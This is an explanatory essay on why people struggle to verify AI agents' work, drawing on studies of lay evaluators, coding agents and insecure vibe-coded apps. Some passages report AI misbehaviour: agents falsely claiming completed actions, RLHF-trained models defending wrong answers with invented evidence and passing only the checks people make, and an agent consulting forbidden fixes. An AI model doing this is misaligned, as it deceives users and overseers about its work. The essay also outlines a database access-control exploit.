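# Delegating tasks to AI agents when the user cannot check the result

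## What does it mean that a user cannot verify a task?

An AI agent is a software system that carries out a task in several steps and can act on files, accounts or websites, whereas a chatbot only answers. People now give agents work they could not do themselves, such as writing software, drafting court papers, keeping books and making payments. Delegation means handing over a task and the authority to carry it out. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) stress in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that it also raises the question of who is accountable for the outcome. Delegation can happen almost by default. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) counts leaving an AI's output unrevised as a transfer of decision authority. Delegation becomes difficult when the user cannot tell good work from bad.

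The owner of a bicycle repair shop, for example, wants her customers to book online. She describes the site to an agent in two sentences. Within the hour, the agent writes the pages, creates a database for names, phone numbers and pick-up addresses, and puts everything on the web. She books a repair from her own phone, and the booking appears in her calendar. But the database has no access rule, so anyone who sends it a request directly, without going through the booking page, can download every customer's record. She cannot see this problem because her screen would look the same if the rule were there.

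### Four questions about the same piece of work

The test booking is evidence, but it covers less than it seems to. It helps to separate four questions: did the agent do what the shop owner asked, is the work right, did she ask for the right thing, and did anything else change?

She can partly see whether the agent did what she asked, because she wanted bookings and got one. But suppose she also asked for a nightly backup and the agent reported that it had set one up. The report doesn't prove that the backup exists, and she will find out only when she needs it. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025) counts both false claims to have performed an action and false claims to have given a correct answer when measuring how often a model hallucinates.

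The missing access rule is a failure of a different kind. Here the agent did build the thing she described, and built it badly.

The request itself can also be incomplete or mistaken. She forgot to mention that the shop has only one repair stand, so the site accepts three bookings for nine o'clock. Or she may not have needed her own site, since a ready-made booking service would have spared her from storing customer records. Better checking does not remove this problem, because a test can show that an answer is wrong without showing what the right one would have been. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) models how much human effort AI-assisted work still takes, and in its model specifying the task takes effort even when software can check every output perfectly.

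Finally, the agent may have changed something nobody asked about. To put the site under the shop's web address, it had to edit settings that also direct the shop's email. If it got one line wrong, invoices that suppliers email to the shop now bounce, and testing the booking page would not reveal this.

Verifying work means finding out whether it is right, not just whether it looks right. The shop owner did a surface check, which needs no expertise, such as seeing whether the program runs or the document looks complete. Surface checks catch some failures, such as a site that crashes at the first booking, but an agent's work tends to look finished whether or not it is right. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) argues that readers cannot establish the reliability of scientific work by inspecting its surface, because plausibility is what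 generation produces.

Stein's *When the Machine Is Usually Right* describes two ways a user without the relevant background can miss an error. She may not know what a good result looks like, or she may not notice that anything has gone wrong and so have no reason to look. Both apply to the shop owner. She does not know that a sound site has access rules, and she would not recognise any trace left by a stranger who copied her customer list.

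### Verification cost

Verification cost is the time, money and expertise that a given person needs for a given chance of catching an error. The definition includes a chance because hardly any check is certain. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models this with a detection function, φ(s), which is the probability that checking effort s will catch an error, and a cost of that effort, C_v(s). In the standard version of the model, each further unit of effort adds less to the chance of detection and costs more than the one before. The model also allows for a time budget. A tight budget can make thorough checking impossible and push people towards delegating or checking less. Someone who runs a shop all day and has an hour in the evening is in roughly this situation.

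How hard a task is to verify depends on who is checking as well as on the task. A web engineer could find out in minutes whether the shop's database is open to outsiders by sending it one request without logging in. The shop owner would first have to learn that a database can respond to requests from outside the site, that rules govern this, and where to find those rules. She might spend a month on it and still miss the fault. She could pay the engineer to check, but she would also have to judge whether he is competent, which she is not well placed to do either.

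Research on expert services supports the view that the difficulty of checking a task depends on what the user knows. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) observes that a patient with a medical education may be able to judge whether a treatment is necessary, which removes the usual problem of depending on an expert. *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) cites a study from the Swiss canton of Ticino in which the general population had a third more operations than doctors and their relatives. It also cites a field experiment in Athens in which taxi drivers took significantly longer detours with passengers who seemed not to know the best route. The Swiss figure could reflect other differences between doctors' families and everyone else. The taxi result is harder to attribute to other differences, because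 the experiment was designed to test how a passenger's apparent knowledge affected the driver's behavior.

Tomašev and colleagues treat verifiability as a characteristic of the task, high for mathematical proofs and low for open-ended research, and use it to sort tasks by how much trust delegating them requires. This works for comparing tasks that the same person would check, but it doesn't account for who that person is, which is most of the shop owner's problem.

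She also lacks a good basis for deciding where to look. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) gives the payoff from using an AI on a task x as

U(x) = 1 − σ²(x)/q,

where σ²(x) is the expected squared error on that task and q is large when the stakes are low or verification is easy. Not using the AI pays zero, so using it is worthwhile whenever σ²(x) is smaller than q. The catch is that the user does not observe σ²(x). She may know that the agent does well on programming tests overall, and this tells her little about its handling of access rules on her site.

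The size of the work also matters. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) models partial checks of generated documents and finds that a passed check is weaker evidence about the whole document as the document grows and the checking budget stays fixed, especially when errors are sparse. As an invented example, suppose that half of all booking sites contain exactly one faulty part among twenty and the other half contain none. An engineer has time to inspect five parts and recognises any fault he looks at. He will find the fault in a quarter of the bad sites. If he finds nothing, the probability that the site is sound rises from 50 percent to about 57 percent. With two hundred parts and the same five inspections, it rises to only about 51 percent. An agent can produce the larger site at little extra cost to the user, but the engineer has no more time to inspect it.

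### When checking is cheaper than doing

Some tasks are much easier to check than to do, so even an outsider, a person doing a task that belongs to another occupation, should be able to check them. Bonato (2018), a mathematician, uses the example of a sudoku. Filling in the grid may take an hour, but checking it only means confirming that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains every digit from one to nine. Mathematicians call the class of problems whose answers are easy to verify NP, and whether all of them are also easy to solve is an open question. Wei, in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, also starts with sudoku. He considers the asymmetry between solving and checking one of the most important ideas in AI now that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, works across many kinds of task.

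Unlike most paid work, a sudoku has complete rules that anyone can learn in a minute, and everything relevant to the answer is on the page.

A security review has none of these. A reviewer can show that the booking site is unsafe by finding one way in, but to show that it is safe, he has to rule out every way in, including those nobody has thought of yet. A comment in the online discussion *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* attributes the difficulty to the adversary, because the check has to hold for all possible inputs and someone may be searching for one that defeats it. It also suggests that intuition misleads here because people tend to pick problems that are easy to verify. This seems plausible, and it would explain why the sudoku comes to mind first.

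Legal strategy is hard to check for another reason. If a lawyer advises a client to settle, judging that advice requires working out what would probably happen at trial, which means redoing much of the lawyer's work. Waiting for the result doesn't help much, because sound strategies sometimes lose, poor ones sometimes win, and the result may take years. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) names slow feedback and scarce expertise as the two forces that drive up the cost of verification. It also argues that chatbots and image generators found their markets early because people could check the output intuitively and at negligible cost. That advantage disappears with longer and more complex agent tasks.

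Checking a result can cost far more than producing it, even when an AI agent does the checking. *VEX-Bench* (2026) compared the cost of generating misinformation articles with the cost of having an AI agent fact-check them. With the cheapest models, an article cost about 0.1 cents to produce and more than 20 cents to check, a ratio above one hundred. Web searches made up roughly two-thirds of the checking cost on average. With more expensive generators, the gap narrowed, but checking still cost several times as much as production. *VEX-Bench* estimated the checking costs from the agent's activity, and false news is an unusual product, so the ratio will not apply to booking sites.

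### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists have long had terms for this situation. Phillip Nelson distinguished search qualities from experience qualities in 1970 and restated the distinction in *Advertising as Information* (1974). Buyers can judge search qualities, such as the style of a dress, by inspection before they buy. They discover experience qualities, such as the taste of a brand of canned tuna, only afterwards. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them. Their typical example was repair services.

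*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) describes two ways later authors have used the term "credence good". In the first, the buyer can tell how well the result serves her but does not know what she needed. For example, her car runs again, but she cannot tell whether it required a new engine or a small adjustment. In the second, she knows what she wants but cannot observe whether she got it, as with organic food. Agent work can be a credence good in both senses. If the agent builds the bicycle shop a booking system fit for a hotel chain, the owner sees only that it takes bookings. She sees the same thing if the system leaves her customers' data exposed. The paper already listed software among its prime examples, along with medical treatment and taxi rides in an unknown city.

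Nelson wrote about qualities and not only about whole products, which suits agent work better because one site has qualities of all three kinds. The shop owner can judge the colours and wording before the site opens. After a few weeks, she will know whether customers find it convenient. She may never be able to judge how well it protects their data, because if a customer starts getting fraudulent calls, neither of them will know where the caller found the number. A public breach would show her that the protection had failed, but only after the data had been exposed.

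According to Chiu and Karni, the original analysis assumed that the customer lacks the expertise to assess what she needs, and that the same expert both diagnoses the problem and does the work because combining the two saves money. An agent also does both. It decides what the site requires, builds it and then reports that the site is ready.

The parallel is limited because the economic literature is mainly about fraud, such as a mechanic replacing working parts to earn more. Tomašev and colleagues write that most present-day agents arguably have no such hidden agenda, though they point to experiments in which models behaved deceptively and to the risk that developers train a system towards a flawed objective. Unintentional error is the more ordinary worry with agents, but commercial incentives still matter. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* models competing agent services that choose how much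 effort to put into verification. A service has some reason to do less of it if customers cannot tell the difference.

### What an agent adds to advice

Much of this applies to chatbots as well. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) points out that a consumer who relies on a language model for expert knowledge cannot adequately evaluate its expertise. Stein gives the example of an office worker who asks a chatbot whether a contract clause is enforceable, skims the confident reply and sends an email based on it.

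But in that example a person still sends the email. With a chatbot, nothing happens until somebody copies the code, signs the letter or makes the transfer. An agent with authority to act can put its work into effect before anyone reads it. The shop owner's booking site was live before she had seen any of its code, and strangers could have copied the first customers' records before she thought to ask anyone about it. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish reversible actions, such as drafting an email or flagging a database entry, from irreversible ones, such as sending the email or deleting a database. Checking after an irreversible action can prevent further harm but cannot undo the action.

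An outsider who does not understand the code cannot verify it by reading it. The pause was useful mostly because it gave them a chance to show the work to someone who does understand it.

### The client of a lawyer or an accountant

People have always delegated work they could not check. A client usually cannot tell whether her lawyer chose the right strategy or her accountant treated an expense correctly. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) note that people entrust their money to financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay, and their health to doctors who give their case less thought than they would like. This makes sense when the expert's greater competence outweighs the difference in aims, so being unable to check the work is not in itself a reason to refuse to delegate it.

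The client cannot check the work herself, but she can rely on the professional's licence, liability for bad work, and reputation. If the shop owner had hired a web developer, she would have been no better able to read the code. Web developers generally don't need a licence, but she could have held the developer to a contract, and the developer would have had a reputation to protect.

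## Can people judge AI work outside their own field?

The bicycle shop owner is invented, but researchers have put real people in similar positions by giving them AI output about law, medicine, programming or data analysis and recording how they judged it. None of the experiments matches her situation exactly. The experiments with complete outsiders mostly used chatbots, while those with agents recruited people who could program a little or who worked at a technology company. When researchers tracked particular errors, participants usually missed more than they caught, and they often felt confident about work they had misjudged.

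In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) gave 100 people in the UK short answers to 18 legal questions about traffic, planning and property. Each participant read nine answers from GPT-4o and nine from lawyers, and rated how confident they would feel acting on each, on a scale of one to nine. The half who knew who had written each answer rated the two sources about equally (7.42 for the model, 7.30 for the lawyers). The half who did not know rated the model's answers higher (7.23 to 6.74). A second experiment with 78 new participants gave the same result with a smaller gap. In a third, 110 people tried to tell the sources apart and did only slightly better than chance.

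Nobody graded the answers for accuracy, so this doesn't show that people chose worse advice. It does show that lay readers have little basis for judging it. One person asked about a fence whose colour and material the council had rejected. The lawyer replied that a fence within the height limits needs no planning permission, and that colour and material matter only in special cases such as conservation areas. The model cited sections of two planning acts and advised complying with the council. Both answers read like legal advice, but they would lead the client to do different things.

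### Polish in place of quality

Readers who cannot assess a text's content can still judge its style. The model's legal answers were shorter than the lawyers' (an average of 124 words versus 170) and scored as harder to read. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that participants may have mistaken complexity for quality, but did not test this.

An orderly style is weak but real evidence that a human writer knows the subject, since someone who can write clearly about planning law has probably spent some time on it. This doesn't hold for a language model, which writes just as clearly whether or not it has the law right. Readers who take plausible wording as a substitute for truth are making a mistake that an essay in Scientific American calls "epistemia". *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes a related effect. People normally start checking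 when something feels difficult, and a fast, fluent answer removes that feeling, especially for novices.

When an agent does the work, the finished form of the product adds to the impression. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists a data-science exercise that a large software company had used in hiring. The participants had 30 minutes and an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The data did not record who had left, and the instructions stated this.

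On its own, the agent filled the gap by inventing a proxy for leaving. In a simplified example, it might label everyone who attends few meetings as a leaver and then "predict" that label from the number of meetings. The predictions nearly always match the label because the model only recovers the rule that produced it, but this doesn't help identify who will actually leave. The user sees a complete notebook of code, results and explanations, with an accuracy of around 90 percent or more.

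Fifteen participants handed in a working model. Eleven of those models had this fault, and none of the participants who built them had noticed it. Two designers completed every required part of the notebook but could not explain afterwards how the model worked, and had not realised that the record of departures was missing.

Ma and colleagues also had the participants review a flawed analysis without any AI help. Seventy percent objected to a step that wrongly excluded everyone who did not use the software under study. Nobody noticed that the text discussed what a negative correlation would mean even though the reported correlations were around −0.005, which is practically zero. Readers can catch the first error from the text alone, but they have to compare the text with the numbers to catch the second.

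Expertise helped less than one might expect. Seven of the nine novices who built a model missed the fault in it, as did four of the six experts. The groups are too small to establish a difference between them, although the only two participants who noticed or avoided the fault were data scientists. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), a larger study of news articles with 1,054 participants, found a correlation of 0.35 between self-reported expertise and accurate judgment. Expertise would then account for about an eighth of the variation in accuracy between people. Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which teachers also missed errors in AI output.

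### Facts the user does not know to give

In ordinary use, the quality of AI work also depends on what the user tells the system, and an outsider often doesn't know what matters. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference this makes. The 1,298 participants, recruited in the UK, read descriptions of everyday medical situations written as if the reader were the patient. They had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose among five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A fourth used whatever they would use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

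When given the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 percent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2 percent. People without a chatbot did better than those using the models at naming conditions and about equally well at deciding what to do.

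Part of the loss came from what users typed. In conversation, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 percent of cases, well below their rate with the full description. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with only some of the necessary facts. In nine of these, the user never added more. The participants had every fact on the screen in front of them but didn't know which ones to pass on.

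Users also lost information after the chatbot had answered. In roughly half of the conversations that contained a relevant condition, the user left it out of their final answer. The chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions on average, of which 34.0 percent were correct. Of the conditions that users then listed, 38.7 percent were correct, so picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions would have worked nearly as well.

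A user who sees only one conversation has little chance of spotting an error. For example, two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly advised to seek emergency care, and the other was advised to lie down in a dark room. Anyone who compares the two conversations can see that something is wrong, but each user saw only their own.

The data are from autumn 2024, and a newer chatbot might ask better questions. Doctors ask them because patients may not know which symptoms are important. Scores on medical exams won't show whether a chatbot has improved at this. Even simulated conversations were a poor guide to how real people would do. When the researchers had a language model play the patient, it did better than real people, and how well it named conditions in each situation was unrelated to how well they did.

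An agent that does not ask questions may also finish the job before anyone discovers a missing fact. The bicycle shop owner forgot to mention that she has only one repair stand. A developer who had made booking systems before would probably have asked about this.

### The agent's report of success

After a long task, an agent usually writes a summary of what it did, and this may be the only part of the work that an outsider can read. The summary can be wrong because the agent claims to have done something it never did, such as setting up a nightly backup, or because it overlooked an earlier failure. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of what goes wrong between people and agents, includes cases in which an agent misunderstands the situation and carries the error into later steps with no sign visible to the user. Suppose the command that should create a backup folder fails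 and the agent doesn't notice. It then schedules nightly copies to a folder that doesn't exist and reports a working backup in its summary.

A summary can mislead even when every sentence in it is true. The employee model did reach the accuracy reported in the notebook, but only someone who understood where the labels came from could tell that the number was worthless.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how people respond when all the visible evidence suggests success. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python, a programming language, each completed six small tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained an error that the automatic checks missed, so the screen showed a pass. The instructions had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. People readily recognised faulty code when the checks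 visibly failed, but they found and fixed the error in only 28 of the 71 cases where the checks passed.

In 65 of the 71 cases, people went beyond the required check, but what they did often could not have exposed the error. In one task, the agent had to total a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its code would not necessarily reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero, but a person has to suspect the refunds before she can think of that test. In 23 cases, people never went beyond general checks. In five others, they ran a test that exposed the error but did not recognise what the output meant.

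People with more programming skill fixed more of the hidden errors. Self-described beginners fixed 16.7 percent, intermediate programmers 39.1 percent and advanced programmers 57.1 percent. These percentages are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Even the beginners could write simple scripts, which the shop owner cannot, so she would presumably do worse. Experience with AI agents was not associated with success, which suggests that practice in delegating does not by itself teach people to check the results.

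Someone who can't design a test can still ask the agent whether it is sure, but the reply is hard to interpret. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), the question "Are you sure?" led models to change their answers in 4 to 11 percent of cases, although it contained no new information. The user can't tell whether a changed answer is a correction or just a reaction to what looked like an objection. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, one designer asked the agent whether the notebook met all the requirements, and a software engineer had agents criticise each other's work. Both ended up with complete notebooks but missed the fault in them.

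Watching the agent's steps can also give users false confidence. When participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) accepted a wrong answer, they often justified it by saying the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. A lay person can miss an error in a step she doesn't understand, even when all the other steps look reasonable to her.

### Training on human approval

Training can make errors harder to find. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give the kinds of answers that human judges approve. If the judges overlook certain errors, the training does not discourage those errors and may reward whatever makes them easy to overlook.

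In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge the work of two small models, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote programs. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it.

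RLHF made evaluators approve more of the output, but the models hardly became more accurate. When training used general user preferences, approval of the answers rose by 9.4 percentage points while correctness fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025). Evaluators approved 46.7 percent of wrong answers before this training and 70.2 percent afterwards. With a reward designed for the specific task, that share rose from 41.0 to 65.1 percent. *The Policy Cliff* discusses the experiment as an example of a flawed reward pushing a model into a different style of behaviour.

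After training, the question-answering model defended wrong choices with selective or invented evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and some of its faulty programs passed every test the evaluators devised. The programming result follows partly from the experiment's design, because Wen and colleagues had no large collection of human judgments about code and instead rewarded the model for passing two simple tests. They chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The experiment therefore shows what a model learns when it is rewarded only for passing the kinds of checks people tend to make.

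Later work is consistent with this effect but does not establish how large it is in current agents. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of top-rated answers to more than 80 percent. In one of the tests, it also increased unverified claims, vague qualifications, empty rhetoric and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements). Ma and colleagues used a much newer model than Wen and colleagues did, and people still missed its errors. But the experiment did not include a version of the model without RLHF, so it cannot show that RLHF was responsible.

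### How well users judge themselves

Missing errors would matter less if people could tell when a task was beyond their ability, because they could then ask for help. But in 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed a hidden error in their code, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Less experienced programmers were not correspondingly less confident. People judged their own effort somewhat better. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants were more likely to catch the error on tasks they said they had checked more thoroughly.

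Ma and colleagues found a similar gap between confidence and quality. Participants who trusted AI more at the start were much more confident in their finished notebooks (a correlation of 0.68), but their notebooks were no better. Novices also misjudged how closely they would supervise the agent. Seven of the twelve claimed more involvement than the researchers observed, and none claimed less. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reported a similar misjudgment on simple tasks, where people expected to use AI 20 percent of the time but the actual rate was 38 percent.

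Robin Welsch and colleagues at Aalto University studied self-assessment more directly. They gave about 500 people logic problems from the Law School Admission Test and let half of them use ChatGPT (Live Science, *The more that people use AI*). Among people working without help, those who score worst usually overrate themselves most. With ChatGPT, low and high performers overestimated their scores by similar amounts (PsyPost, *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*). The ChatGPT users also scored no higher than ChatGPT did alone, because they sometimes accepted its wrong answers or overrode its right ones.

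People may miss an error even when they know enough to find it. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* describes experiments in which Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the University of Pennsylvania gave people reasoning and knowledge questions, with ChatGPT as an optional aid. *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* reports that the 1,372 participants accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2 percent of the time. Some of them could presumably have worked out the right answer if they had tried. But greater effort would not have been enough for the programmers who saw the telltale output and did not recognise it.

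### Learning from results

Users can learn from a few bad experiences what an agent gets wrong and adjust, but only if they recognise its mistakes. Stein gives the example of satellite navigation, which sent some early users down dead-end roads and even into lakes until people learned when to question the directions. Drivers discover such mistakes within minutes and need no expertise to recognise them.

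Quick feedback seems to help. Halfway through the programming experiment, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had done. The share of hidden errors that people fixed then rose from 27.8 percent to 51.4 percent. They checked no more often than before, but when they had evidence of an error, they recognised it more often. Practice may explain part of the gain, and one participant began to suspect a trap in the questions. Average confidence barely moved, from 4.17 to 4.09 out of five, so people got better at finding errors but not at knowing when they had missed one. The researchers could also give this feedback because they had planted the errors and knew about all of them, whereas nobody can give the shop owner a complete list of errors.

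In ordinary work, the consequences of an error may reach someone other than the person who could have checked. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) cites research on service workers who did not validate AI-generated content, mainly because no one was paying attention to the errors. With agents, the consequences may also come too late to be useful. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* points out that the user may get control back only after the agent has taken the important action.

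What a user learns about an AI's reliability on one task may not carry over to another. In an experiment described in Scientific American, researchers at Boston University warned students that ChatGPT tends to summarise academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics. The students then checked its summaries more often, but the warning had no significant effect on how often they checked its mathematics. Some of them already trusted AI with numbers before the experiment. Similarly, a user who has caught an agent inventing a quotation may still trust it with her accounts.

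Users learn least from failures that rarely become visible. Suppose, as an invented example, that 30 percent of an agent's jobs contain a serious fault, and that one fault in ten causes trouble the user notices. After ten jobs, she has accepted three faulty ones on average, but there is a 74 percent chance that she has noticed nothing wrong. With a much better agent, with faults in 10 percent of its jobs, that chance would be 90 percent. If she initially thought she was equally likely to have either agent, ten jobs without noticeable trouble would raise her estimate that she has the better one from 50 percent to only 55 percent. If an engineer who recognises every fault inspected just two of those jobs and found both sound, that alone would raise her estimate from 50 to 62 percent.

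## What happens when people who cannot read code put an agent's software into use?

Vibe coding, a term the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined in February 2025, means describing a program in ordinary language and letting an AI agent write it. By early 2026, Lovable, a company whose agent builds web applications this way, reported more than eight million users and over 100,000 new applications a day (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026, *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*). Such tools let people who have never read a line of code put an application on the internet, though experienced programmers use them too.

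The tools make superficial checks easy. *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (2026) examined four of them. In three (Replit, Lovable and Bolt), a chat window is on the left and a preview of the running application fills the rest of the screen. Users can see at once whether a button works, but the preview doesn't show what a stranger could do with the database, whether the data would survive a bad command, or whether anyone will fix a flaw found next year.

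### A working page without access rules

The bicycle shop's missing access rule is a typical flaw and comes from the way many of these sites work. Highload's *Темний бік вайб-кодування*, a Ukrainian article about insecure vibe-coded apps, explains that popular AI builders generate pages that send requests directly to a hosted database service such as Supabase.

When a customer opens the booking page, her browser downloads the page's code, which contains the database's address and a key. The key is meant to be public. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, it is safe to expose as long as the owner has set up row-level security, a set of rules in the database that determine which rows each visitor may read or change. One rule might let a customer read only her own bookings. Without any rules, anyone with the key can access everything in the database.

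The shop owner sees a calendar with free slots, but an attacker can open the browser's built-in list of network requests and find the one that fetched those slots. He changes the request to ask for every column of the table and sends it again. If the database's access rules are in place, he gets an empty list or an error. If they are missing, he gets every customer's name, phone number and pick-up address. Palmer's *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (2025) describes essentially this attack and notes that it requires no action by the site's users.

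Opening the site in a private browser window, without logging in, would not help the owner, because she would still see only what the page displays.

Trial and error doesn't help either. If a rule is too strict, the calendar stays empty, so she complains and the agent loosens the rule. She has nothing to complain about when a rule is too loose, because everything works. Repeated complaints therefore fix the rules that are too strict but leave the loose ones in place.

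### Working code and secure code

In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a benchmark called SusVibes to measure how often agents write code that works but isn't secure. They searched open-source Python projects for cases where programmers had fixed a security flaw. For each case, they took the version from before the fix, removed the whole feature that contained the flaw, and had a language model write a request describing only what the feature should do. An agent then had to rebuild the feature. One set of tests checked whether it worked, and another checked whether it had the old flaw.

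The current version has 186 tasks. SWE-Agent running on Claude 4 Sonnet produced the most working solutions. Its code worked in 57 percent of the tasks but was both working and secure in only 11.8 percent, so about four in five of its working solutions were insecure.

In one task, the agent wrote the function that checks passwords in Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The function worked, but it responded immediately for accounts without a usable password and took longer for usernames that didn't exist. An attacker who times the responses can work out which usernames exist, yet nobody would notice the flaw just by logging in.

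Warning the agent about security weaknesses helped only a little. When Zhao and colleagues told it exactly which type of weakness to avoid, the share of solutions that worked and were secure rose from 11.8 to 15.1 percent, while the share that worked, secure or not, fell slightly to 55.4 percent. When the agent had to identify the likely weaknesses itself, 50 percent of its solutions worked, and 14.5 percent worked and were secure.

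These numbers do not measure how often ordinary agent-written code is insecure. Zhao and colleagues chose features that human programmers had already got wrong once, so the tasks are unusually easy to get wrong, and the benchmark cannot show that agents do worse than people. But in every project someone later found and repaired the flaw, and the bicycle shop has nobody to do this.

Newer agents do better. Endor Labs, a company that sells code-security tools, has tested commercial agents on the SusVibes tasks throughout 2026. The first row of the table comes from Zhao and colleagues, the next two from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, and the last two from Haynes's *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (2026).

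| Agent and model | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Agent, Claude 4 Sonnet (2025) | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 84.9% | 11.2% | 13% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

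The first row is not strictly comparable with the others, because Endor Labs excludes a few tasks with overly strict security tests and discards solutions that an agent copied or remembered. Compagna (2026), in *Is AI Coding Safe?*, reports that one agent looked up the original fix in the project's history in 163 of 200 tasks, despite instructions not to.

Endor Labs has a commercial interest in finding insecure code, but when it repeated some of the original tests, its early results were close to the published ones. Its later results also show progress, which a company selling a remedy has little reason to exaggerate. Even so, more than half of the working code from the two newest models in the table failed the security tests.

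Compagna suggests that the lag exists because code that doesn't work produces failed tests and complaints, which developers can use to train a model. Insecure code that works produces no such signal until someone exploits it. The bicycle shop owner has a similar problem with loose access rules.

Haynes also estimates what it would cost to find the secure solutions. Claude Fable 5.1 produced 156 that worked, of which 67 were secure, but a reviewer would have to read all 156 to know which. If each took half an hour to review at $100 an hour, the review would cost $7,800, compared with $672 for running the agent. The half hour is a guess and applies only to a reviewer who can read code.

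### Flaws in live applications

Deng and colleagues studied whole applications on the open internet, whereas benchmarks test single features. They searched GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, for projects in which Claude Code or Lovable had made the first version and had written at least 90 percent of both the changes and the lines of code. They found 9,041 applications, 8,695 of them web applications. Of these, 984 were live, and they examined 200 of the live ones, chosen at random.

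Four AI audits of each application produced 11,150 reports of possible flaws, which the researchers reduced to 2,125 by merging duplicates. Another agent tried to work out whether an attacker could exploit each flaw, sending harmless test requests to the live application when possible. Two of the researchers then reviewed what remained by hand and confirmed 1,186 flaws.

Ninety-one percent of the applications had at least one flaw, and the average was about six. Deng and colleagues rated roughly two thirds of the flaws high or critical. Broken access control, the shop's problem, was among the most common types. One live application belonged to a healthcare provider and exposed a large amount of customer information. It also had a flaw that gave an attacker full control of its server.

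The audit shows that agents' insecure code reaches the public and may handle real users' data. It does not show how much of the insecurity comes from using agents, because it covered no applications that people wrote themselves. Public GitHub projects also don't show whether their makers could read the code.

Counts from security companies are harder to interpret. Futurism's *Vibe Coded Apps Are Spilling Users' Personal Information*, which relays a report in Wired, says the security firm RedAccess found 5,000 vibe-coded apps with virtually no security, and that 40 percent of them exposed sensitive data. A Chinese article, *AI批量造App，也在批量埋雷* (wiwi, 2026), says RedAccess found about 380,000 publicly accessible items, of which about 5,000, or just over one percent, contained sensitive company information. The two accounts disagree about what the 5,000 had in common, and RedAccess benefits from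 alarm about such leaks, so the figure shows little more than that many exposed apps exist.

### The exposed data in apps built with Lovable

Linkable, a site built with Lovable, turned LinkedIn profiles into personal websites. On March 20, 2025, Matt Palmer changed one of the page's database requests and received the whole table of users, including the email addresses of about 500 people. Palmer worked for Replit, a Lovable competitor, so he had a stake in the result. According to his account, Lovable denied the problem when he raised it publicly, then deleted its posts and temporarily took the site down.

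He and a colleague then wrote a script that visited the home pages of 1,645 projects in Lovable's showcase and tried the same change on every database request it found. By the next day, it had found 303 places where data was open to strangers, in 170 of the projects (10.3 percent). The exposed data included phone numbers, payment details and keys to other paid services. The script did not log in or look beyond the home pages, so it would have missed flaws elsewhere on these sites. On April 14, an engineer at Palantir independently found the same problem and posted about it.

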